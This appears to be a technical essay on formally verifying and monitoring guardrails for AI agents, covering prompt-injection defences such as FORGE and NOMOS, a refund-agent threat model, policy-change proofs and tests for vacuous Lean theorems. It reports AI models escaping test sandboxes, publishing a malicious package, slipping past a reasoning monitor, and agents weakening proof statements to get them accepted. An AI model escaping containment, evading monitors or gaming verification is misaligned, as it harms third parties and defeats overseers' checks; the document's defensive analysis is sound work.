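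The theorem about a single agent is correct, but it assumes that the user's instruction is trustworthy. That assumption was false for the notification agent, whose "user" was another agent passing on database text. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, every team with a tool that returns untrusted data has this gap. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately. On their extension of AgentDojo to teams, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the remedy. The gap therefore made little difference to that set of attacks, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

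### FORGE: a contract on what the monitor sees

FORGE checks each of the agent's actions just before it happens, without changing how the agent plans. It keeps a graph of events, such as messages, tool calls and tool results, with an arrow from each event to any later one it may have influenced. Policies are rules written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One policy blocks an email to an outside address if both untrusted text and confidential data may have influenced it.

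Stated in the template, the guarantee is that for every execution with complete mediation and faithful observation, no action that the policy denies takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, influences, actions and identities it uses.

The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, since the monitor blocks what the policy denies. Nearly everything that could go wrong involves one of the conditions failing to hold, and Palumbo and colleagues deserve credit for spelling them out.

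Observation can be faithful even if the graph has extra arrows, which make the monitor stricter because an action seems to depend on more than it does. A missing arrow is dangerous because the policy may not connect an email to the secret file it draws on. When the agent software calls a language model, FORGE therefore draws an arrow from every message in the conversation to the model's answer. The monitor may still decide before the graph is complete if one piece of code starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't intercept their messages individually.

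The condition also concerns only what happened in the system. FORGE can faithfully record that a customer gave illness as the reason for cancelling, whether or not the customer was ill.

Because the arrows run from one agent to another, FORGE suits teams of agents better than CaMeL does. In a test with a team that looks up drug labels, agents without FORGE made 40 unapproved accesses in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and every answer was still correct. An attack on one agent can't reuse an approval from another session, because the policy requires approval within the same session.

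On AgentDojo, 14.1% of attacks succeeded against agents whose only defence was having the user's request repeated to them. Adding FORGE with a policy on where each action's arguments came from cut this to 0.9%, or 0.2% excluding cases in which FORGE had blocked every harmful call. The remaining successful attacks were all in the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check in this setup. FORGE also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. Narisetty and colleagues, comparing defences of this type, rate FORGE's protection of confidential data as partial and say its handling of side channels depends on the policy.

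### What 2026 did to the usual exclusions

Many threat models assume that the agent's environment is sealed and that someone else is responsible for preventing escapes. Several incidents in 2026 tested that assumption.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its language models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. A theorem that assumed "no network access" would still have been true, but it would have guaranteed nothing about these tests because the assumption was false.

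The false assumption was also hard to notice. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January. A monitor that reads a language model's reasoning would have missed the malicious package case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. No outsider had planted instructions in these tests, which is a good reason to list the language model as a possible attacker even when nobody around it is malicious.

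The problem at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was overly broad permission rather than failed isolation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access against real people. AISI has since tightened access and added monitoring during tests.

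Real escapes happen too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's language models had been exploiting security flaws to leave their test environments before they breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on the warning signs.

There is also new evidence about what an attacker can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both language models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted any way in, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the network's design had undergone threat modelling and a security review. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra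 succeeded 12 times out of 12, with the fastest run taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50. The tests were run with the safeguards switched off and no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The result undermines any decision to exclude sandbox escapes on the grounds that attackers lack the skill or patience to find one, though it doesn't give a rate of escapes, because a company network is not a sandbox. Excluding escapes is now a strong assumption for a system like Tether, which exists to let agents run arbitrary commands. It is a much weaker assumption for the refund gate, where the language model can send only an order number and an amount, so it would first need a flaw in the code that reads those two values.

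A designer can also replace part of the exclusion with something checkable. They can try to reach the internet from inside the agent's environment, before launch and after every configuration change. They can also keep the payment password out of that environment. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so an agent that bypasses the monitor doesn't have the credential it needs.

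### A threat model for the refund agent

The shop's agent chats with customers and reads their emails and order notes. It has one tool for looking up orders and another for refunds, and it cannot run code. The shop has removed correct_price and put a lock around the gate's check and update.

| Line | For the refund agent | In the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | The shop's money: refunds on an order never total more than its price | The property, R(t, o) ≤ paid[o] |
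| Not protected | Personal data; whether a refund is due; whether the order belongs to the customer asking | Absent, so each needs its own rule and theorem, or a test |
| Attackers | A dishonest customer, anyone whose text reaches the agent, the language model itself | No term stands for any of them |
| Attacker controls | The order number and amount in every call, and how many calls the agent makes | "For every sequence of refund calls" |
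| Timing | Calls from many chats may arrive at the same moment | "For every interleaving", which the lock reduces to a sequence of whole calls |
| Attacker knows | The gate's code, the policy and every price | Nothing to add, because the gate uses no secrets |
| Channel: tool calls | Only refund moves money, and every refund call goes through the gate | Refund calls are the actions in the formal model; complete mediation is an assumption |
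| Channel: reply text | The agent may promise money, but staff never pay because of a chat | Assumption |
| Channels: files, network, background processes | The agent cannot run code, and the payment password is outside its environment | Assumption, which the shop tests after every change |
| Channel: other agents | Any other agent that issues refunds uses the same gate and the same totals | Their calls are part of the same sequence |
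| Trusted | Order records, stored totals, the lock, the code between agent, gate and payment service, the payment service, the operating system, Lean and its compiler, staff who can change any of these | Assumptions; in the formal model, prices are fixed and never below zero |
| Excluded | Break-ins to the shop's servers, which its security team handles; fraud by staff, which its auditors handle; refunds through the customer's bank, which its accounts department handles | Absent |
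| Review | Whenever the shop adds a tool, an agent or a way to pay | The formal model may need new actions and the theorem a new proof |

The theorem to prove is that if prices are fixed and none is negative, then R(t, o) ≤ paid[o] for every order o and every sequence t of refund calls, however calls from different chats interleave at the gate. The shop can conclude that the agent never pays out more than an order's price only if every assumption in the right-hand column also holds.

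## Turning a written policy into a formal property

The shop's written policy is that a customer may never get back more than they paid. Somebody has to turn that policy into a formula, and Lean can't check whether the formula matches the policy.

### One call or the whole history

A per-call property depends only on one tool call and fixed facts such as the price, while a history property also depends on earlier calls. The shop's sentence describes a history property, though a quick reading suggests the per-call property "each refund is at most the price". That property would allow two $50 refunds on order 17, which together exceed the $80 price.

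Per-call properties are easier to check because the gate needs no memory, and they are enough for many rules, such as a ban on emails to outside addresses. If whoever wrote the policy would object to the agent making the same allowed call a hundred times, a per-call property is too weak and the rule needs the call history.

Logicians write history properties with past-time operators, which let a formula at one step of a trace refer to earlier steps:

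- O p ("once"): p is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- H p ("historically"): p is true now and was true at every earlier step.
- Y p ("yesterday"): there was a previous step, and p was true then.
- p S q ("since"): q was true at some step up to now, and p has been true at every step after that.

These operators can't add, so the refund property also needs a running sum. Let allowed(o, a) be true at a step where the gate allows refund(o, a), and let R(o) be the sum of the amounts it has allowed on order o up to and including that step. The property is:

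for every order o and amount a, H( allowed(o, a) → a > 0 and R(o) ≤ paid[o] ).

The arrow means "if … then". The theorem to prove is that this formula is true at the end of every trace. Two refunds of $50 would make R(17) equal to 100, so a gate that allowed both would violate the formula. The condition a > 0 also means that a refund of −$80 can no longer offset one of $160, so the proof now needs the gate's check for amounts of zero or less.

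The operators are most useful when the order of events matters. Suppose the shop wants customers to confirm refunds. The formula O confirm stays true for ever after a single yes. If each confirmation should count only once, a refund must instead satisfy Y(no refund S confirm), meaning that the customer confirmed earlier and no refund has happened since. The two versions disagree at the third step of this trace:

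| Step | Event | O confirm | Y(no refund S confirm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer confirms | True | False |
| 2 | Refund of $30 | True | True |
| 3 | Refund of $20 | True | False |

Choices like this can change a study's results. Yu and colleagues measured how often an unprotected airline agent broke its written policy when it changed bookings or other records. The rate was 66.3% of changes if every change needs its own confirmation, but 36.8% if one confirmation can cover a batch of changes that the agent has announced.

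### Current state or earlier events

A gate can enforce a history property without storing the whole history. The refund gate keeps one total per order. For p S q, a gate can keep a single true-or-false value. At each step, the new value is true if q is true now, or if p is true now and the old value was true.

The designer still has to decide whether a rule should depend on a past event or on what the shop's records show now. For example, a rule that customers get a refund only after returning the item could require that the warehouse scanned the parcel at some earlier step, or that the order's status is currently "returned". If the shop has since sent the customer a replacement, the scan still happened, so the event version allows the refund and the state version may not. But if the agent has a tool that edits the status, the event version is safer, because the agent could mark an order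 "returned" when no parcel has arrived.

Facts can also be missing, and the effect depends on the type of rule. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, has prohibitions, which block a call while some condition is true, and preconditions, which block it until some condition is true. When the gate has no information about the condition, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for confirmations and authorisations. NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has approved a payment.

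### Access to resources or flow of information

An access property restricts who may use a resource, while an information-flow property restricts where the information in it may end up, by whatever route. For example, the shop's agent must never send one customer's address to another customer. No access rule can express this, because the agent needs permission both to read addresses, so that it can check deliveries, and to send messages.

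*Tether* handles such rules with labels. In its simplest example every file is either Public or Sensitive, and a combination of data takes the stricter label. The formal model has 11 kinds of action, each with a fixed effect on the labels:

- Copying a file gives the copy a label at least as strict as the original's.
- Reading a file makes the label of the agent's working memory at least as strict as the file's.
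- Writing to a file makes the file's label at least as strict as that of the agent's working memory.
- Uploading a file changes no labels, but the policy allows it only if the file is Public.

In the earlier inventory example, the status report becomes Sensitive even if the agent copies the data through a temporary file, so the gate denies the upload. One rule covers any number of intermediate copies. A monitor that keeps only a log of events has to reconstruct the route the data took. According to *Tether*, policies for such monitors cover only a fixed number of steps, so an attacker could evade them by copying the data more times than the policy covers.

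Two labels would not work for the shop, because once the agent had read any address, everything it wrote would be Sensitive, including its reply to the customer who lives there. A label could instead be the set of customers whose data may be present. Combined data would get the union of its sources' sets, and the gate would allow a message to a customer only if the message's set contained no other customer. These labels are covered by *Tether*'s proofs, which apply to any ordering in which every two labels have a least label above both and a greatest label below both.

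The labels are conservative because Tether can't determine which bytes of a program's output came from which input. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved from the first to the second. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs whose actions it could trace.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

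*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that mechanisms that watch a single execution and stop it before it breaks a policy can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if each trace can be judged on its own, every violation occurs at a definite point in the trace, and nothing later can repair it. The refund limit qualifies because once a customer has been refunded $100 for an $80 order, the trace violates the limit whatever happens next.

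The promise that every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one is a liveness property. A monitor can never report a violation, because the refund may still come however long the customer has waited. A 14-day deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a monitor can detect a missed refund on day 15. But a gate still can't enforce the deadline, because it can only block calls. The shop would need another program that issues overdue refunds or alerts the staff.

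Other policies concern sets of traces, which Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call hyperproperties in their paper of that name. The best-known example is non-interference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider sees. Suppose the agent can read a confidential fraud score for each customer, and its replies must reveal nothing about the score. Because a language model's replies are partly random, the property has to be about possible traces:

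for every possible trace and every other score the customer might have had, there is a possible trace with that other score and the same messages and replies.

A monitor can't check this by watching one conversation. The reply "we need a few more days" reveals something about a customer's score if only customers with high scores get it, but not if customers with low scores get it too. This definition is still weak, because it is satisfied as long as both groups can get the reply, even if one group gets it far more often.

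In practice, designers enforce a stricter safety property that implies the property they want. The shop could withhold the fraud score from the agent, or forbid the agent from replying after reading it. Labels on files and messages protect less, because an action that doesn't happen has no label. In the CaMeL salary example, the absence of the second email also reveals information.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds this kind of limit into its method. It treats the AI as an oracle that may produce any well-formed action, and it guarantees only "boundary-enforceable" properties, which refer to events at the boundary between the AI and the world, the arguments of actions, and the state. The refund limit is such a property, but the honesty of a reply is not, because it depends on the reply's meaning, which events, arguments and state don't capture.

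### The gate that denies everything

A gate that denies every refund satisfies the refund theorem, because R(o) is then always 0. The same is true of any safety property that holds when nothing happens. A safety theorem therefore needs a companion stating which legitimate tasks must stay possible. For the refund gate, this companion can be exact:

in every reachable state, for every order o in the shop's records and every amount a > 0 with refunded[o] + a ≤ paid[o], the gate allows refund(o, a).

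With both theorems, the shop knows that the gate denies a refund only when it has to. The proof is short because none of the gate's three checks denies such a call.

Larger policies rarely have such a neat description, so the designer lists tasks instead. The shop's list might include a full refund in one payment, a refund of $50 followed by one of $30, and alternating refunds on two orders. For each task, the designer proves that some trace completes it. Lean can prove this by running the formal model on that trace.

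A gate could allow every task on the list at the start and still lock an order after any denied call. A customer who asked for $90 by mistake could then never get the $80 they were owed. The property should therefore require that the agent can refund the remainder in every reachable state in which the customer could still get money back.

Yu and colleagues encountered such a failure when they had a language model translate a shop's policy. The policy required authenticating the user at the start, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the only two tools that could authenticate anyone. The rule would have satisfied any theorem against unauthorised changes, but it would also have prevented customers from getting anything done.

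### Compiling a policy with NOMOS

NOMOS uses ordinary code to split the policy document into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause five times. It can choose conditions only from a fixed list that people wrote in advance, each with code to evaluate it. A checker, which uses no prover or solver, compares every proposed rule with the tools' names and inputs and repairs or rejects defective rules. NOMOS then keeps the proposals that win a majority vote.

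Yu and colleagues tested it on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It reduced 79 airline proposals to 10 rules and 53 retail proposals to 5, mostly because many were duplicates. The checker found structural defects in 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones. Some rules depended on an argument the tool doesn't have, and some required confirmation just to look up a flight. When the researchers switched off all the checks on a separate set of proposals, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

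A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and NOMOS turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. To catch such errors, the researchers replay recorded conversations from an unprotected agent and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a successful run. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay did not reveal another error, in which the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows.

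With the gate, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The researchers measured this with separate rules they had written by hand. Although the airline agent made only a third as many changes as before, its chance of completing a task in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, so the gate was not simply stopping it from working.

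The results on AgentDojo were less even. This benchmark comes without policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of policy for each of its four areas of work:

| Area | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Tasks completed without attacks, no gate | Tasks completed without attacks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
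| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rules in Slack, travel and workspace let the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named. They interfere most with legitimate tasks that depend on names the agent finds by reading, because they block those names along with any an attacker planted. On Slack, the gate denies almost everything. Listing the tasks that must stay possible would have revealed this problem before anybody ran an attack.

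### Turning instructions into Cedar policies

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses an existing policy language, Cedar, instead of a fixed list of conditions. One language model writes Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and any policy documents. Cedar's own tools check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. A second language model judges whether the rules match the text, and the first revises them in response to the criticism.

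Mondl and colleagues call the results "formally verified policies". The formal checks establish that the rules are well formed and free of certain conflicts. A language model judges whether the rules match the written policy, and the proofs about Cedar itself don't cover that judgement.

The test used MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had already written an 88-rule policy for it and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave the full policy to their pipeline. They also had a language model transcribe some restrictions from the code by Hong's team, because these could not be derived from the policy's text. They then replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked.

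The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record, depending on the test condition. Mondl and colleagues treat this as evidence that the rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones. However, the rate was almost as high on ordinary tasks (253 of 259 runs) as on tasks designed to provoke violations (99 of 99). A gate that denied every change would have scored 100%, so we can't tell from these rates whether the rules follow the policy or are just stricter than it.

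The agents might have done better in live use. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with and to get confirmation before making a change. An agent could have done both after a denial, but a replay doesn't let it respond. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage rather than usefulness, and they warn that developers may switch off protections that are too narrow.

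Cedar stores no state, which is another obstacle for rules that depend on earlier events, such as "one patient per session" and "check allergies before prescribing". Mondl and colleagues plan to add rules about the order of actions.

### How much of a policy can become rules

Nobody has a general figure for the share of a written policy that can be formalised, and the available figures measure different things. Hong and colleagues programmed 23 of their 88 rules (26%). NOMOS found candidate rules in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy (75%) and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy (67%). The NOMOS percentages are generous because they include a section even if only one of its sentences led to a candidate rule.

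Leaving clauses out can let many violations through. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations that got past NOMOS's gate came under two clauses for which it had no rule, one on where refunds may go and one against exchanging an item for itself. Both would be easy to formalise, but others are harder. Yu and colleagues left the confirmation clause out of their hand-written rules because a program can't reliably check that the agent listed the details of a change before the customer agreed.

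Even a clause that can be formalised may have more than one reasonable reading. Yu and colleagues compared their hand-written rules with a language-model judge's verdicts on 159 calls and found 77 disagreements. The judge had the facts wrong in 30 of these, and the rules were wrong in 3. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly over how many changes one confirmation covers, and one remained unresolved.

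A useful record lists every sentence of the policy with the rule that enforces it, the chosen interpretation, and who approved it. Sentences with no rule stay on the list so that the shop can handle them another way. NOMOS does part of this by storing the original sentence with each rule. When its gate blocks a call, it returns that sentence to the agent.

### Proving what a policy change allows

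Policies also change, and an agent that runs for weeks may need new permissions many times. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes how OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, uses an SMT solver to examine such changes. The basic question is one of containment:

is there a request x such that new(x) is true and old(x) is false?

If no such request exists, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. If one does exist, the solver returns an example.

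Suppose the shop's agent may look up parcels on a courier's server. It can send GET requests, which read data, to any path that begins with /parcels/. Parcel 17 has gone missing, and to report it the agent needs to send a POST request, which submits data. It proposes this change:

```
old(x):  host = courier  and  method = GET
         and  path begins with /parcels/

new(x):  host = courier  and  (method = GET or method = POST)
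         and  path begins with /parcels/
```

Any request that satisfies new(x) has the right host and path, so it can fail old(x) only if its method is POST rather than GET. The solver might return a POST request to /parcels/17/address, which would let the agent redirect the parcel. The agent could then propose a narrower change that keeps the old permissions and adds only POST requests to /parcels/17/lost. To confirm that this is the only addition, the reviewer excludes those requests from the search and runs the solver again, and it finds no others.

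According to NVIDIA, OpenShell can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface for some kinds of traffic. Strict containment would be useless as a test for approving a policy change. The agent proposes a change because the gate has just denied a request, so any change that helps must allow something new.

OpenShell's developers therefore look for particular kinds of new access. As one of them, zredlined (2026), describes it, the agent responds to a denial by proposing a narrow change, and the prover examines what that change would add to the policy. If the prover reports no new findings, the system approves the change in about a second. Otherwise, a person reviews it using the prover's evidence. "No new findings" is a weaker result than containment, and it depends on the developers having thought of every dangerous kind of access.

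If the prover compares each policy only with the previous one, a hundred harmless-looking additions may together give the agent access that nobody would have approved all at once. The operator can prevent this by setting an upper limit on access in advance and checking that every new policy stays within it.

Two policies are equivalent if each contains the other. Checking for equivalence is useful when somebody simplifies a rule. In Google's example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production, and an agent shortens it to "in production and port 80, or port 443". Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. A solver can find the difference immediately.

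These questions are easiest when the policy language is simple. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar and a path to policies about time as another. Comparison is decidable if some procedure always finishes with a correct answer.

Containment also determines which proofs still hold after a change. Suppose that in every state, the new gate allows only calls that the old one allowed, that both update their state in the same way, and that denied calls change nothing. Then the old gate would also have allowed every sequence of calls that the new one allows, so any safety theorem about those sequences still holds. The theorems about legitimate tasks may fail, so the designer has to prove them again. When a change only adds permissions, the tasks on the designer's list stay possible, but the safety theorem needs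 a new proof.

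## Detecting theorems that are trivial, vacuous or mis-stated

A proof checker accepts any theorem with a valid proof, however little it establishes. A trivial theorem follows from the definitions alone and would hold for a useless guardrail too. A vacuous theorem is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. A mis-stated theorem is true and has content, but it isn't the result its authors claim.

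People usually make these mistakes by accident, but AI systems that write both the statement and the proof have an extra reason to make them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

### Seven ways to prove too little

The refund gate is enough to illustrate all the common faults. In Lean it looks like this:

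```
structure State where
  paid     : Nat → Int     -- price of each order, 0 if unknown
  refunded : Nat → Int     -- the gate's running total per order

structure Call where
  order  : Nat
  amount : Int

def check (s : State) (c : Call) : Bool :=
  decide (0 < c.amount ∧
          s.refunded c.order + c.amount ≤ s.paid c.order)

def gate (s : State) (c : Call) : Bool := check s c

def step (s : State) (c : Call) : State :=
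  if gate s c then
    { s with refunded := fun o =>
        if o = c.order then s.refunded o + c.amount
        else s.refunded o }
  else s

def R (s : State) : List Call → Nat → Int
  | [],     _ => 0
  | c :: t, o =>
      (if gate s c ∧ c.order = o then c.amount else 0)
      + R (step s c) t o
```

`Nat` is Lean's type for whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `Int` also includes the negative ones. `step` gives the state after a call. `R` adds up the amounts in the calls that the gate allows on one order. The theorem worth proving is:

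```
theorem limit (s : State)
    (hp : ∀ o, 0 ≤ s.paid o)         -- no price is negative
    (h0 : ∀ o, s.refunded o = 0)     -- no refunds yet
    (t : List Call) (o : Nat) :
    R s t o ≤ s.paid o
```

The brackets contain what the theorem takes as given, the last line is the conclusion, and ∀ means "for every". The proof is the one from the first section, by induction on the length of the trace. Each variation below looks similar but proves much less.

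Hypotheses can contradict each other. Suppose one programmer marks unknown orders with a price of −1, using order 0 as the placeholder, and another assumes that no price is negative:

```
theorem vacuous (s : State) (t : List Call) (o : Nat)
    (hp : ∀ o, 0 ≤ s.paid o)
    (hu : s.paid 0 = -1) :
    R s t o ≤ s.paid o := by
  have h := hp 0
  omega
```

No state satisfies both hypotheses, so any conclusion follows from them. The proof never uses the gate, and the same two lines would also prove false claims, such as that every order gets a million-dollar refund.

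A conclusion can repeat the gate's definition. The next theorem means "if the gate allowed the call, the check passed":

```
theorem repeats (s : State) (c : Call)
    (h : gate s c = true) : check s c = true := h
```

The whole proof is the hypothesis `h`, because `gate` is another name for `check`. The theorem would hold whatever condition the programmer put in `check`.

The difficult part can end up in an assumption. Suppose the author adds this hypothesis to `limit`:

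```
(h : ∀ s c, gate s c = true →
       s.refunded c.order + c.amount ≤ s.paid c.order)
```

The proof assumes that the gate never allows a call that would exceed the limit, which is the one thing the gate's code has to ensure. The proof still looks respectable because the induction takes some work.

A type can make a conclusion impossible to violate. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 80 − 100 is 0. The following theorem, which a reader might take to mean "the remaining balance is never negative", therefore always holds:

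```
theorem balance (paid refunded : Nat) :
    0 ≤ paid - refunded := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem holds for an order of $80 with $100 in refunds because subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. With `Int`, 80 − 100 is −20, and Lean would reject the proof. The same mistake in the gate itself would be worse, because a check that `paid - (refunded + amount)` is at least 0 would allow every refund if the three numbers were natural numbers. Writing the condition as `refunded + amount ≤ paid` avoids subtraction.

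The formal model may give the attacker no moves. Here the agent can only look up orders, and a lookup changes nothing:

```
structure Lookup where
  order : Nat

def look (s : State) (_ : Lookup) : State := s

theorem noMoves (s : State) (t : List Lookup) :
    t.foldl look s = s := by
  induction t <;> simp_all [look]
```

The `foldl` expression is the state after all the lookups in `t`. In this formal model, the agent can't exceed the refund limit because it can't issue refunds. In practice, an author is more likely to leave out one dangerous action than all of them, as with the `correct_price` tool in the section on threat models.

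A postcondition can be too weak. With the same hypotheses as `limit`, one could prove this about the gate's own running total:

```
(t.foldl step s).refunded o ≤ s.paid o
```

If a programmer forgets to update the total, it stays at 0 and this conclusion remains true even if the agent keeps refunding $50 on order 17. `limit` avoids this problem because `R` adds up the allowed calls themselves.

Finally, an author can swap two quantifiers. Suppose the shop only wants to show that refunds on each order have some upper limit. The statement should be `∃ cap, ∀ t, R s t o ≤ cap`, which means that a single cap works for every trace. The swapped version lets each trace have its own cap:

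```
theorem swapped (s : State) (o : Nat) :
    ∀ t, ∃ cap, R s t o ≤ cap :=
  fun t => ⟨R s t o, Int.le_refl _⟩
```

The proof sets the cap to whatever amount the agent refunded in that trace, so if the agent refunds a million dollars, the cap is a million dollars.

### Seven tests, cheapest first

Most of these faults can be found without reading the proof, which is a slow way to find them. The following tests check the statement and the definitions it uses, and assume that the proof is complete and has no hidden axioms.

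1. Unfold every definition. Replace each name in the theorem with its definition until only logic and arithmetic remain. `repeats` then becomes "if p, then p".
2. Find a case that satisfies all the hypotheses. For `limit`, a state in which order 17 costs $80 and nobody has had a refund will do. For `vacuous`, the search fails, and trying to write the case down soon shows why.
3. Exhibit an allowed action and a denied one. The correct gate allows a $50 refund on order 17 and denies one of $90. In the formal model that has only lookups, nobody can even write down a refund.
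4. Replace the gate with one that always allows. Change the body of `check` to `true` and run Lean again. If the proof still passes, the theorem doesn't depend on what the gate checks.
5. Break one rule at a time. Such a mutation test might delete the line that updates the total, change ≤ to <, or drop the check for positive amounts. A change that lets the agent do harm should make the proof fail.
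6. Try to prove the negation of a version that ought to be false. If the limit is one dollar below the price, a single $80 refund on order 17 breaks it, so Lean should accept a proof that the altered theorem is false. If Lean accepts a proof of the altered theorem instead, something is wrong with the hypotheses or the types.
7. Ask a second person to restate the theorem in words. They should see the Lean statement and its definitions but not the written policy, and someone else should then compare the two.

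Lean can check the examples for the second and third tests by direct calculation:

```
def s17 : State :=
  { paid     := fun o => if o = 17 then 80 else 0
    refunded := fun _ => 0 }

example : gate s17 ⟨17, 50⟩ = true  := by decide
example : gate s17 ⟨17, 90⟩ = false := by decide
```

The table shows which test is the first to catch each fault reliably.

| Fault | First test to catch it | Does the proof pass with "always allow"? |
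|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses nothing satisfies | Find a case that satisfies them | Yes |
| Conclusion repeats the gate's definition | Unfold every definition | Yes |
| Difficult part in an assumption | Always allow | Yes |
| Wrong type | Work through a refund that should be denied: 80 − 100 gives 0 | Yes |
| Attacker has no moves | Exhibit an allowed refund | Yes |
| Weak postcondition | Break one rule: delete the update of the total | No |
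| Swapped quantifiers | Always allow | Yes |

The "always allow" test takes a minute and exposes six of the seven faults, so it's the best choice if there is time for only one test. It misses the weak postcondition because a gate that always allows but still updates its total would push that total above the price, and the proof would fail, as it should.

A proof may fail just because its old steps no longer fit the new definitions, so a violation is needed to confirm that the theorem is false. With the "always allow" gate, two $50 refunds on order 17 make `R` equal to 100, so the theorem is false for that gate. For a gate that denies everything, the companion theorem about legitimate refunds should fail instead.

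There are some mis-stated theorems that only the second reader is likely to catch. Suppose order 17 has a list price of $80, the customer used a $10 coupon, and the `paid` table contains list prices. `limit` passes the first six tests. A second reader who looks up where the table comes from would report that refunds never exceed the list price, and the shop would notice that its policy limits refunds to what the customer paid.

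### Vacuity detection and its successors

Researchers in model checking automated some of this detection in the 1990s. Their standard example is the property that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, which holds in a system where nobody ever makes a request. In 1997, Beer and colleagues described a way to detect such cases. Their method also produces an "interesting witness", which in this example is a run of the system that satisfies the property and contains a request.

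Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) extended the idea to check whether every part of a formula affects its truth. The method replaces one part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the harder formula also holds, the original part made no difference. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the target as properties that hold and can be strengthened without failing.

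The refund property from the previous section was:

H( allowed(o, a) → a > 0 and R(o) ≤ paid[o] )

Replacing everything after the arrow with "false" gives H( allowed(o, a) → false ), which means the gate has never allowed a refund. For the correct gate, the model checker finds a trace that violates this harder formula, such as a single refund of $30, and that trace is the interesting witness. A gate that denies everything satisfies the harder formula too, which shows that it satisfies the original formula only vacuously.

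Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) argue that vacuity detection should accompany every model-checking run. But Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless. For example, a rule about gift cards holds vacuously in a shop that doesn't sell them, and there is nothing to fix.

Current tools apply similar checks to program contracts, which, like VeriGuard's Hoare triples, pair a precondition with a postcondition. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts that language models wrote for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. Its tool uses Verus to try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. If either proof succeeds, the contract is worthless.

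These two checks caught only 104 of 7,081 generated programs that Verus had accepted, so outright triviality was rare. Weak contracts were more common. For example, one function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection, but its contract fixed the length of the result without requiring the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would have permitted [9].

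To find such cases, Wang and colleagues also tested each contract on known right and wrong examples and compared it with a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three kinds of check. Some of the other contracts may still be right, since 55% of the flagged programs failed only because Verus couldn't prove that their contracts matched the reference. The researchers also reviewed 61 suspicious reference contracts and judged 36 to be possibly defective.

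A mutation test then checked the examples themselves by changing correct contracts in a known direction. The examples caught 391 of 394 contracts with a precondition that was too strict, and 334 of 415 with a postcondition that was too weak. For a guardrail, a weak postcondition is the dangerous kind of error, and the examples missed 81 of them.

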